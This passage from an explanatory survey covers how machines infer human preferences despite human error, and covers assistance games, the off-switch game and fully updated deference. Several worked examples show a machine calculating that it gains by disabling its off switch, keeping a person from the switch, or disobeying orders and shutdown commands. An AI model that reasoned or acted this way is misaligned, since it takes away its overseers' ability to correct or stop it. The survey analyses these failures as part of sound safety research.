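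A weakness of the reply is that nobody can independently check whether people infer each other's preferences correctly. When the cashier offers to look for the wallet and the customer thanks her, she takes the thanks as confirmation, but this is more behaviour, which she interprets using the same assumptions. People are also much better at recognising that someone wants his wallet than whether he is in the right career.

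No one knows exactly what the assumptions are, either. One commenter on Rohin Shah's survey of possible solutions, *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, doesn't know why people do so well, and guesses that they may be born with the right prior. Another suggests that people use their own brains to simulate other people's similar brains, which would explain why they have more trouble understanding someone whose brain works unusually. If so, much of the error model is in the brain, and people may be unable to write it down even though they use it constantly.

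### Writing the bias down

Psychologists have described many errors, and a researcher can build one of them into the machine's model. Evans and colleagues did this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs, using a small simulated town with a vegetarian café and two identical donut shops. One walker sets off on the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. She would have gone to the other shop, which was closer, if she had wanted a donut from the start, and she would have kept walking if she had always preferred the café. A hyperbolic discounter might do what she did, because the donut becomes tempting only when it is near. Another walker with similar tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

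The machine evaluates many combinations of how much a person values each place, which places she believes are open, how steeply she discounts future rewards, whether she foresees her own temptation and how noisy her choices are. It uses Bayes' theorem to find the combinations that best explain her walks. In one test, a person went to a donut shop twice and once took the longer route to the café. The machine assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A model without temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café trip as noise.

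Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. This matches the machine's estimate well, but the margin of error is seven percentage points, so it is also consistent with an even split. Clearer evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which they told 120 people that the walker knew the town and had gone to the café before. These people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Both experiments used human judgement as the standard of success, and the researchers list finding an alternative to it as a priority.

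The normative assumption here is that a person's preferences are the values she assigns before discounting. Observing her walks cannot establish that discounting is a mistake, but most people would probably accept the assumption in the case of donuts.

Chan and colleagues found that a known bias can even make behaviour more informative. But people have hundreds of biases, and a machine would need to identify which ones are operating and how strongly. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) consider it hopeless to know exactly which bias a person is displaying.

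### People who can't think of everything

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replace the list of biases with one general source of error. Planning takes effort, so people plan a little, act, and then plan again.

In their model, a person who needs a plan starts with a random budget, which limits how many situations she can consider before acting. She tends to consider the most promising situations first. For a situation $s$ and a goal $g$, the model estimates the total cost of a plan that passes through $s$ as

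$$f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting there and $h(s,g)$ is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal. The probability that she considers $s$ next is proportional to $e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$, so a larger $\gamma$ makes her search more random. When her budget runs out, she heads for a promising situation that she has found, and plans again when she gets there or when something unexpected happens. This resembles the Boltzmann rule, except that the randomness is in her thinking and not in her actions.

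The difference matters when someone's plan fails. In one test, a player moves through a maze with three gems and several locked doors, and each key works only once. A player who wants the blue gem uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to it, without realising that she should have collected two other keys first. She can no longer reach the gem, but the machine still infers that she wanted it.

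Eight people watched ten recordings, six of which showed poor or failed plans, and judged which gem the player wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the new method, and at 0.51 with those of an IRL method that used the Boltzmann rule. In one recording, the player goes one way, then turns back to fetch a key she needs for the blue gem. The Boltzmann method still favoured the yellow gem, because it treats undoing a move as ordinary noise.

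Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on recordings of five real people. Three-quarters of the way through a recording, its best guess at the person's goal was right 79% of the time in the gem maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a puzzle with five. The samples are small, but the method had no information about how these particular people planned, so a simple error model can work reasonably well on real behaviour.

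However, the machine's task was made much easier because it only had to choose from a short list of sensible goals, which excluded goals such as wasting keys for fun. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the goals people pursue are practically infinite, and that many are only steps towards other goals. Limited planning also accounts for only some errors. It might explain why someone orders cake without thinking about her weight, but not why someone smokes while knowing what it will do to him.

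A more ambitious version of this idea explains biases in general as the best use of a limited brain. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that many biases might be optimal in the environments where people evolved, and that a machine could use this to infer which planners are likely. But they think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it would assume people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

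### Learning the planner from examples

Machine learning usually replaces handwritten rules with training, so perhaps a machine could learn the planner too. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network. Because this is impossible without assumptions, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They then compared two further assumptions.

One assumption was that the machine knows what the person wants in some tasks. It uses those tasks to learn a planner, a model of how she turns goals into actions, then keeps the planner fixed while it infers her goals in the remaining tasks. The other assumption was that she is close to rational. The machine then starts by training a network to imitate simulated people who plan perfectly, and adjusts this planner and the inferred rewards together until they fit her actual behaviour.

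Shah and colleagues tested both methods on twelve kinds of simulated people. Four kinds were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one that foresaw its temptations and one that did not. The other six were noisy versions of these. The simulated people moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and the machine had 8,000 examples of how each kind behaved. The researchers measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. They also moved the walls and measured how often the machine correctly predicted a person's next step.

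| How the machine models the planner | Reward collected, average for all twelve | Reward collected, optimal person | Steps predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that starts near-optimal, then adjusts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
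| Network that adjusts from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation of near-optimal planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Both methods therefore beat the fixed assumptions on average, by about seven to ten percentage points over the Boltzmann network. The network that started at random predicted the optimal person's steps better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The same happened with the people who were biased but not noisy. One would expect this from Christiano's fourth premise, since the network was better at predicting people but much worse at working out what they wanted.

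The exact calculation, by contrast, predicted few of the optimal person's steps, partly because several steps are often equally good, but it inferred her rewards almost perfectly. It also collected between 87.5 and 98.9% of the reward for the five people who were biased but not noisy, more than either learning method did, even though it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work in this task because, if a person eventually reaches the best square and stays there, the machine can identify that square however foolish the route. But the exact calculation could fail when people were noisy, and it collected less than 9% of the reward for two of them.

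The researchers conclude that, for now, machines need something between a fully learned planner and a fixed list of known biases. Better networks may have reduced the drawbacks of learning the planner since 2019, but they would not remove the need for a starting assumption.

They also would not make it true that people plan the same way in different tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. A woman may think ten moves ahead at chess, where everyone knows the goal, and still order lunch on impulse. Her chess games would then be a poor guide to which of her lunch orders were mistakes.

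### What economists assume

Economists have been inferring preferences from choices for decades, and they have standard ways of narrowing down the answer. Rawat and Rust explain that, when choices follow the Boltzmann formula, their frequencies determine only differences in value. With the scale set so that $\beta = 1$,

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of doing so. To get from these differences to rewards, economists commonly assume that they know the discount factor and that people's beliefs about the future match the real probabilities, which they call *rational expectations*. They may also assume that in every state there is an *anchor action* whose reward they know.

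Suppose a woman's colleagues take her to a café, where she orders cake 60% of the time, orders salad 30% and walks out 10%. Ignoring later effects, cake is worth $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$ more to her than leaving, and salad $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ more. If leaving is the anchor and has a value of 0, she enjoys both meals. But if walking out embarrasses her and is worth −2, cake is worth about −0.2 and salad about −0.9. Her orders are the same in both cases, but in the second she would be happier if her colleagues stopped taking her there.

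Some settings have a good anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study of fiction that readers buy one episode at a time. A reader can always stop, so the researchers set the value of stopping to zero and inferred how much each further episode was worth. They could then predict how readers would respond to different prices. In another study, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and used their serves to infer the players' beliefs about the best direction to serve. This gives part of an error model, because a false belief about serving is a mistake if the player wants to win.

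Economists also use inferred preferences to recommend policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Danish car owners, which found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce pollution.

These assumptions mostly resolve a different ambiguity from the one the critics care about. They help economists find the rewards of people who choose well given what they know and want. Rational expectations assumes that nobody orders carrot cake because she wrongly thinks it is light, so a machine that used this assumption would conclude that such a person likes cake more than she does. If an anchor is wrong, the model can still fit her behaviour perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that the anchor is right.

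### People who improve, and people who never do

People often get better at pursuing their goals, and a machine might infer those goals from the direction of improvement. In an example from *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a woman tries many kinds of film before deciding that she likes thrillers best. The paper calls someone like her a *no-regret learner* if her average loss per film shrinks towards zero, measured against always choosing the best kind.

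A machine can learn to choose for her by simply assuming that whatever she watched last is her favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the machine's total loss will be at most 1 more than the limit on hers. But the paper proves that no method can always learn how much she likes the alternatives. Once she watches only thrillers, she gives no further evidence of whether she finds comedies almost as good or unbearable.

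A person who chooses less consistently reveals more about her preferences. Suppose she learns over time how much she enjoys each kind of film, but continues to choose with Boltzmann noise. If she watches comedies twice as often as westerns, the machine can infer how much more she likes them, as long as it knows how noisy her choices are. The paper proves that the average error of a method of this kind shrinks as she makes more choices.

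Both results assume that the person ends up doing what is good for her, apart from noise. That seems reasonable for choosing films, because she soon finds out whether she enjoyed them. It is much less reasonable for a man who experimented with cigarettes in his teens and has smoked twenty a day ever since. His behaviour has also settled, so the machine would infer that he prefers to smoke.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires a limit on how far each person falls short of optimal behaviour, but does not require anyone to become good at the task. Each new person can only narrow the set of possible reward functions, and the paper proves that this can be enough if the people are sufficiently varied, even when none of them is close to optimal.

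The limits might come from exam marks, accident records or the opinions of colleagues, but they have to be loose enough to cover the errors people actually make. If the designer underestimates one person's errors, the machine may discard the correct reward function, and no later data will restore it. As in Ng and Russell's original method, a reward function that gives everything the same score is never ruled out, so the paper adds rules for choosing among the remaining reward functions.

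### Words, actions and brains

*Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests that people may have built-in assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences, and that researchers could give these to machines. Examples are that regret is bad and that lying about one's values is similar to lying about facts. It also proposes assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly lead to the same conclusions about their values.

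Suppose the woman who told her friend that she wanted to lose weight also complains afterwards about having eaten the cake. Temptation would explain both her statements and her eating the cake, whereas if she simply loved cake, both statements would have to be insincere. If we assume that people are usually sincere about their values, temptation is the more likely explanation.

Combining what people say with what they do seems promising, because speech and action tend to go wrong for different reasons. People are most tempted when they are buying something and most eager to impress when they are talking to others, so a value that appears in both their words and their actions is less likely to result from either kind of error. But the machine also needs a rule for when the two conflict, as they did for the Twitter users who engaged with political posts they said they didn't want. When Shah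 wrote the survey, he knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts. He cites one proposal of rules for combining different kinds of evidence, but it does not test them on real problems.

The machine also cannot simply trust what people say over what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values depend on details as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. The machine therefore needs an error model for what people say as well as for what they do.

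It might instead examine how the brain produces behaviour, as in the poker example. An easier way to find out whether Alice wants to win money or flatter Bob is to see what she does when she knows his cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work, but say it does so only because the observer is already making many normative assumptions about her. Interpreting a brain scan would require such assumptions too.

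A reader of Shah's survey recommends working out what values are in psychological terms before trying to write them as a utility function. The reader worries that a utility function might describe someone's choices at one moment without explaining how her values should change when she learns something that alters her picture of the world. The law has to adapt similarly when its concepts no longer fit the world. A good psychological theory of how people revise their values would help, but it would still have to distinguish sensible revisions from mistaken ones.

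### Judgements about error in text

Novels, advice columns, apologies and court rulings are full of judgements that people were tempted, misled, careless or badly informed. A language model trained on enough of this text can learn what people usually count as a mistake. A designer who asked such a model to interpret behaviour would therefore rely on many normative assumptions without having to write them down.

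This is a serious answer to Christiano's worry that writing an error model by hand would be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. It does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because text is also human behaviour, and trusting the judgements in it is a normative assumption. But "what people generally call a mistake is a mistake" is much more plausible than perfect rationality, and it covers far more cases than a list of known biases.

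A language model is least helpful for identifying human errors when people disagree about what counts as an error. It is trained on text by people who think religious fasting is an important discipline and by people who think it is a harmful superstition. If its designers ask it whether someone who fasts is making a mistake, they have to decide whose judgement to use. Choosing the most common judgement would give the wrong answer where nearly everyone has been wrong, as doctors once were about bloodletting.

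Language models might also apply these judgements differently from people. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, offer some indirect evidence. They studied situations in which someone has baked a cake, for example, and asks an expert what it was like. The language model knows how many stars out of five the expert would give it, and chooses what the expert would say from eight options. The researchers fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

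$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}$$

The three terms measure how informative the answer is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights $\omega$ represent how much each matters to the speaker. When people try to be both honest and kind about a terrible cake, they tend to say something indirect, such as that it was "not amazing".

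Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weight the models gave to each goal in the expected direction, but by more than the same instructions did for people. Models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information than to kindness. In eight training runs with smaller open models, the balance between the two seemed to depend more on the base model than on the human-feedback data or training method.

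These experiments measured how language models balance values when they speak, not how well they recognise other people's mistakes, but they still give some reason for caution. If a small change in instructions can make a model much kinder than a person would be, a similar change might affect whether it tells someone that an expensive late-night purchase was a mistake. Whether it does could also depend on the designers' choice of base model.

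A more direct test would give language models the walks that Evans and colleagues showed to people, and compare the models' explanations with people's. Close agreement would show that the models had learned the assumptions people use, but not that those assumptions were correct. People were almost evenly divided on whether the walker preferred the café to donuts.

### How good the error model has to be

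Under Christiano's argument, the machine needs to know only about errors that would affect what it does, so it does not need a complete account of human psychology. In a survey, Shah likewise allows that a somewhat wrong error model might be good enough, and that the inferred utility function might be safe to pursue even if it does not exactly match the person's own.

An approximate model seems most likely to be good enough when the possible goals are few and familiar, and when people go wrong because they lack information or haven't thought far enough ahead. For example, a player who wastes a key while looking for a gem in a maze will usually agree that she wasted it when someone points it out, so the designers can check the error model against her reaction. Temptation is harder, because the woman in the café may defend the cake on Monday and regret it on Tuesday. Long-term questions about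 how to live are harder still, because different error models can lead to recommendations of very different lives, and she may have no settled opinion about which is better.

How far the machine departs from what people already do also matters. The survey mentions *quantilizers*, which rank a range of possible actions, such as those a person might take, by expected utility and pick at random from the top few per cent. Suppose a quantilizer picks from the top tenth of the prescriptions that a doctor might write, and that she would write a lethal one once in a million times. Even if the inferred reward function wrongly ranks lethal prescriptions highest, the quantilizer will write one at most once in 100,000 times. A machine that maximised the same reward function would write one every time.

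However, a quantilizer cannot do much better than the best the doctor might have done on her own. It could make her prescribing more reliable, but would be very unlikely to invent a treatment she would never have considered. Shah's survey argues that economic pressure will make such limits hard to keep, because people will probably use unsafe methods that exceed human performance if safe ones do not. An approximate error model may therefore be enough for a navigation system or a cautious medical assistant, but it may not be enough for the larger jobs Christiano has in mind if the machine optimizes its inferred reward function as hard as it can.

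## Assistance games and whether uncertainty about the goal removes the problem

Before large language models, one naive plan for aligning AI was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour such as the internet, then train a machine to maximise the resulting reward function. Lawrence Chan, who did research on value learning at Berkeley, describes this plan in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* and notes that people saw many problems with it. One response was the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In an assistance game, the machine starts out uncertain what a person values and keeps learning from her while it acts, so it never has to settle on a single reward function. If it guesses wrong, she may be able to correct it.

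### How the game works

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using IRL directly. First, a machine that watched a person's morning routine and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. This is easy to fix by permanently setting the machine's goal to maximising reward for her. Second, IRL assumes that she does the task efficiently while the machine watches, which is a poor way to teach. It would be better for her to explain each step and let the machine try, and for the machine to be able to ask what an unfamiliar button does.

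The game therefore has two players, a human and a robot, who both act at every step. The reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on the state $s$, on both players' actions, and on parameters $\theta$ that represent what the human values. She knows $\theta$. The robot has only a *prior*, which is a probability for each possible $\theta$ before it has seen her do anything. Both players receive the same reward, so both want to maximise the same expected total:

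$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

An assistance game gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although it doesn't reward teaching or learning directly. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected this would learn only that she prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot will infer that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

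The lesson works only if the robot interprets it correctly, and for that it needs a model of the human's planner, including her errors, just as an IRL system does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their ideal solution by letting the human and the robot agree on a strategy beforehand, but they admit that this is not feasible with real people. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the assumption that the human is rational, but the robot still needs some model of how she acts.

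### The case for a machine that stays unsure

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, sets out the defenders' case in a progress report (CHAI, 2020). The centre expects machines without a fixed, known objective to act cautiously, defer to people and let people switch them off, and says they would be provably beneficial under some conditions.

Learning while acting also has a more everyday advantage. A system that first fits a reward function and then acts on it has to ask all its questions before it starts, without knowing which ones will matter. An assistant that learns as it acts can chop the onions that every likely dinner needs, wait until its user is off the phone, and then ask whether her guests eat meat. If it finds out that the guests have cancelled, it doesn't need to ask. *AssistanceZero* (2025), one of the attempts to build such assistants, criticises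 autocomplete tools for predicting what users will do next instead of complementing it.

In an assistance game, the machine's first guess about the goal can be wrong, as long as the machine accepts correction. The best-known argument that it would accept correction concerns an off switch.

### The off-switch game

Even without a built-in instinct for self-preservation, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason.

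The machine in their game is considering an action. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the machine off.

Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −10, and switching off is worth 0. Acting without waiting for her decision is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. If she always decides correctly, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The machine should therefore leave the off switch working, even though the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever probabilities the machine assigns, it never gains on average by bypassing the decision of a perfectly rational person, and it loses on average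 if the action could be either good or bad under those probabilities.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5, so the machine should still defer. At $e = 0.4$, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If she errs more often than that, the machine should disable the switch.

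The threshold depends on how confident the machine is. If it gives the action a probability $p$ of at least one half of being good, waiting is worth $10(p - e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$. It should therefore defer only if $e < 1 - p$, which means her error rate must be lower than the machine's estimated chance of being wrong. A machine that is 60% sure of its plan will defer to someone who errs 30% of the time, but one that is 95% sure will not defer even to someone who errs 10% of the time.

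The machine's error model is now a single number, $e$. The machine cannot observe $e$ directly, and its estimate of $e$ determines whether the person keeps control. If she errs 10% of the time but the machine estimates 45%, it will disable the switch, and she will get 2 on average instead of 5.

Watching her use the switch may not correct the estimate, because different error rates can produce the same record of decisions. Suppose she allows 51% of the machine's proposals. If 51% of them are good and she never errs, waiting is worth 5.1 and acting is worth 0.2, so the machine should defer. But if 60% are good and she errs 45% of the time, she also allows 51%, since $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.51$. Waiting is then worth 1.5 and acting is worth 2, so the machine should disable the switch.

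Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also derive a more general formula for the case where the machine's belief about the action's value $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The gain from waiting, compared with the next best option, is

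$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, so $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's worth. $C$ is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains from her knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if she pressed the switch at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

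Making the machine extremely uncertain doesn't solve the problem. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty made the machine more likely to wait, but beyond a certain point it also made the machine less useful, and the loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, but that too much uncertainty will make it ineffective.

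The guarantee also depends on how the game is set up. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines the assumptions that the game is played only once, that the person is rational, and that giving feedback has no downside. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce a machine that resists correction.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the machine had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants from that source, and then decide for itself.

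Suppose the machine could learn exactly what the action is worth by watching the person for another week. Waiting and then acting only if the action is good is worth 6, while deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. The machine would therefore calculate that its best plan is to keep her away from the switch for that week. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of any other source of information about the action's worth as a third condition for deference, in addition to a well-calibrated machine and a sufficiently rational person.

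This leads to the *problem of fully updated deference*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised against Russell's approach. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and prints an exchange between the two. The machine defers because the person has information it lacks, but this also gives it a reason to learn everything it can from her. Once it expects no more useful evidence, it will maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, and so behave like a machine with one fixed goal. A machine that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown from the beginning.

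Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved part of this in their first paper on assistance games. Once the robot has finished learning from the person and acts alone, its best policy is to maximise reward for the average $\theta$ in its beliefs. If that average is close to what the person values, the policy serves her well. The danger is that the robot finishes learning and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten imagines a machine whose hypotheses are all about which colour of paperclip people like best, so it no longer needs people once someone tells it the colour.

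Russell replies that such a machine would need a prior that gives zero probability to what people really want, which is not what he proposes. Even if the prior excluded the true reward function, he says, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value if it included one that was only 0.1% different. He also argues that waiting and watching are actions too, and that a machine should ask before taking them if they could do harm, for example by blocking a railway line. Yudkowsky answers that the machine could stop listening while still uncertain, if it expected that more evidence would not be worth gathering. He thinks that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the machine's average estimate far from human values.

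Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that it could, even with a prior that includes the truth. Suppose the machine is 90% confident that the woman in the café wants salad but is giving in to temptation, and 10% confident that she wants cake. Both explanations predict that she will complain when the machine takes her cake away and reach for the off switch, so the odds stay at nine to one when she does. If being right about the cake is worth 10 and being wrong is worth −10, the machine expects to gain 8 by ignoring her. It still treats her real values as possible, but it will never give them enough weight to act on them.

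So a wrong prior over planners is enough for Yudkowsky's worry to apply, even if it is less absurd than the prior Russell rejects. How much harm it would do depends on where it is wrong. A prior built on widely shared judgements about error might go wrong mainly where people disagree, and many of those cases, like the cake, have fairly low stakes. But people also disagree about some of the larger decisions they might hand over to machines.

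### Orders that look like mistakes

A person who objects to a machine's plans will usually tell it to do something else before she switches it off. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* At each step of their game, a person gives an order, and the machine either obeys or does what it estimates she would prefer, based on all her orders so far. They proved that if the machine's models are correct, acting on its best estimate of her preferences is at least as good for her on average as always obeying, and better if she is not perfectly rational. As the machine learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

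A machine with a wrong model of human preferences can do worse than if it had obeyed. Milli and colleagues gave simulated people preferences that depended on ten features of each action, then left some of these features out of the machine's model. The machine disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes the person would have been better off with blind obedience. For example, a household robot's model might include dirt and electricity but not noise. If its owner tells it to stop vacuuming because the baby is asleep, the robot's model gives it no reason for the order, so it treats the order as a mistake and keeps vacuuming.

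Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the machine more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend models that are too complex over models that are too simple. They also propose a test for missing features, in which the machine obeys for a trial period and checks whether its own model would have led it to follow the same orders. If not, it goes on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

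*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this test would miss. Suppose a programming error makes the machine treat two different actions as the same. Whenever the person orders the good action, the machine records the order correctly according to its faulty program but carries out the bad one. It passes the test because it predicts her orders perfectly. If the good action is shutting down, she has no way to stop it.

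Carey's main example is a sign error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's values, and the two cases are equally likely. A safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a mistake in the code makes the machine score the −50 case as +54. The faulty machine then scores the risky action higher whatever her values are, so her instructions, including an instruction to shut down, give it no reason to change its choice. She loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. She can never gain more than 2 in the other games, so her average result is negative whatever instructions she gives.

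If the designers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown commands, the average rises to 0.9, because she gets 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty. But a faulty machine may find a way to avoid situations where she can give the command. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't help, because a working machine would then shut down too. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can check rigorously and that overrides the machine even if its prior and reward function are wrong.

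Nayebi develops a related idea in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). The design splits the machine's values into five separate components and ranks deference to people so far above its ordinary task that no success at the task can outweigh it. Nayebi proves that this machine will defer in a version of the off-switch game where each side has only partial information, but also shows that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. A machine could therefore obey every command to shut down and still do more harm than good. Hard-coded deference would make a wrong error model less dangerous, but the machine would still misread what people want.

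### People who don't know what they value

In an assistance game, designers write a prior over reward functions instead of a single reward function. Russell denies that this merely moves the problem. He compares it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing a correct algorithm is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But anyone can check a square root by squaring it, and nobody has a similar way to check what a machine has inferred about someone's values.

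Spizzirri objects that being uncertain about *which* utility function a person has is different from being uncertain about *whether* she has one. A standard assistance game allows only the first kind of uncertainty. If the flat-hunter with circular preferences has not made up her mind, the machine will treat her answers as noisy evidence of a ranking she does not have.

The game also assumes that the person knows $\theta$. If she could state her own reward function, the machine would not need demonstrations or questions to learn it. Alignment is hard partly because people can't do this, and often have to try something to find out whether they like it.

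In *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Chan (2017) changed the game so that neither player knows the reward function and only the human experiences the rewards. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) then studied a simple version in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A "multi-armed bandit" is a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. In each round the human suggests a machine, and the assistant plays that one or another. The human sees the payout, but the assistant sees only her suggestions.

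The experiments used four slot machines and 50 rounds, each paying 1 or 0. Chan and colleagues simulated five ways of learning which slot machine was best. They trained one assistant on the correct model of each learner. Another assistant assumed that the person already knew the best slot machine and occasionally chose another by mistake, which is close to the usual assumption in IRL. The table gives the change in total winnings compared with having no assistant.

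| How the person learns | Assistant with the correct model | Assistant that assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually plays whatever has paid best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Plays each machine as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

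The assistant with the correct model helped every learner except the near-optimal one, who had little room to improve. The assistant that assumed the person already knew what she wanted left four of the five learners worse off than if they had played alone.

Chan and colleagues prove that a similar mistake can be permanent. Suppose a woman tries a new café on a bad day and goes back to her old one. An assistant that books whichever café she has chosen most often will keep booking the old one, so she will never get the experience that would show her she prefers the new one. Chan and colleagues also tested an assistant that modelled how a person learns and could either play slot machines itself or let the person play. It first tried all the machines so that the person could find out what they paid, then observed the person's choices, and finally played the machine it estimated was best.

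The results also show that people can be easy to help even if they choose badly. Someone who switches after every loss does poorly alone, because she keeps abandoning good slot machines. But an assistant that knows her rule can infer from each of her suggestions whether the last round paid, so it has as much information as she does. With its help, she earned only 3.5 less than she would have by always playing the best machine, nearly as small a loss as the best unaided learner's 3.2.

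Some wrong models of how people learn were still useful. An assistant that expected people to choose whatever had worked best so far helped all four of the less skilled learners, while one that expected near-optimal learning made three of them worse off. Chan and colleagues therefore call for research into how people learn what they like. Their experiments used only simulated people who followed simple rules, and the successful assistants had trained on rules that the researchers chose. With a real person, an assistant would have to work out the rule from her choices, without seeing how much she enjoyed the results.

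## How far assistance games have been made to work

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. A machine that is unsure of the goal has to plan for every goal it considers possible, which soon takes too much computation as the number of goals grows. It also needs a model of how people act. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley addressed both problems in the building game Minecraft and tested their assistant with real players.

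### A house that only one player can see

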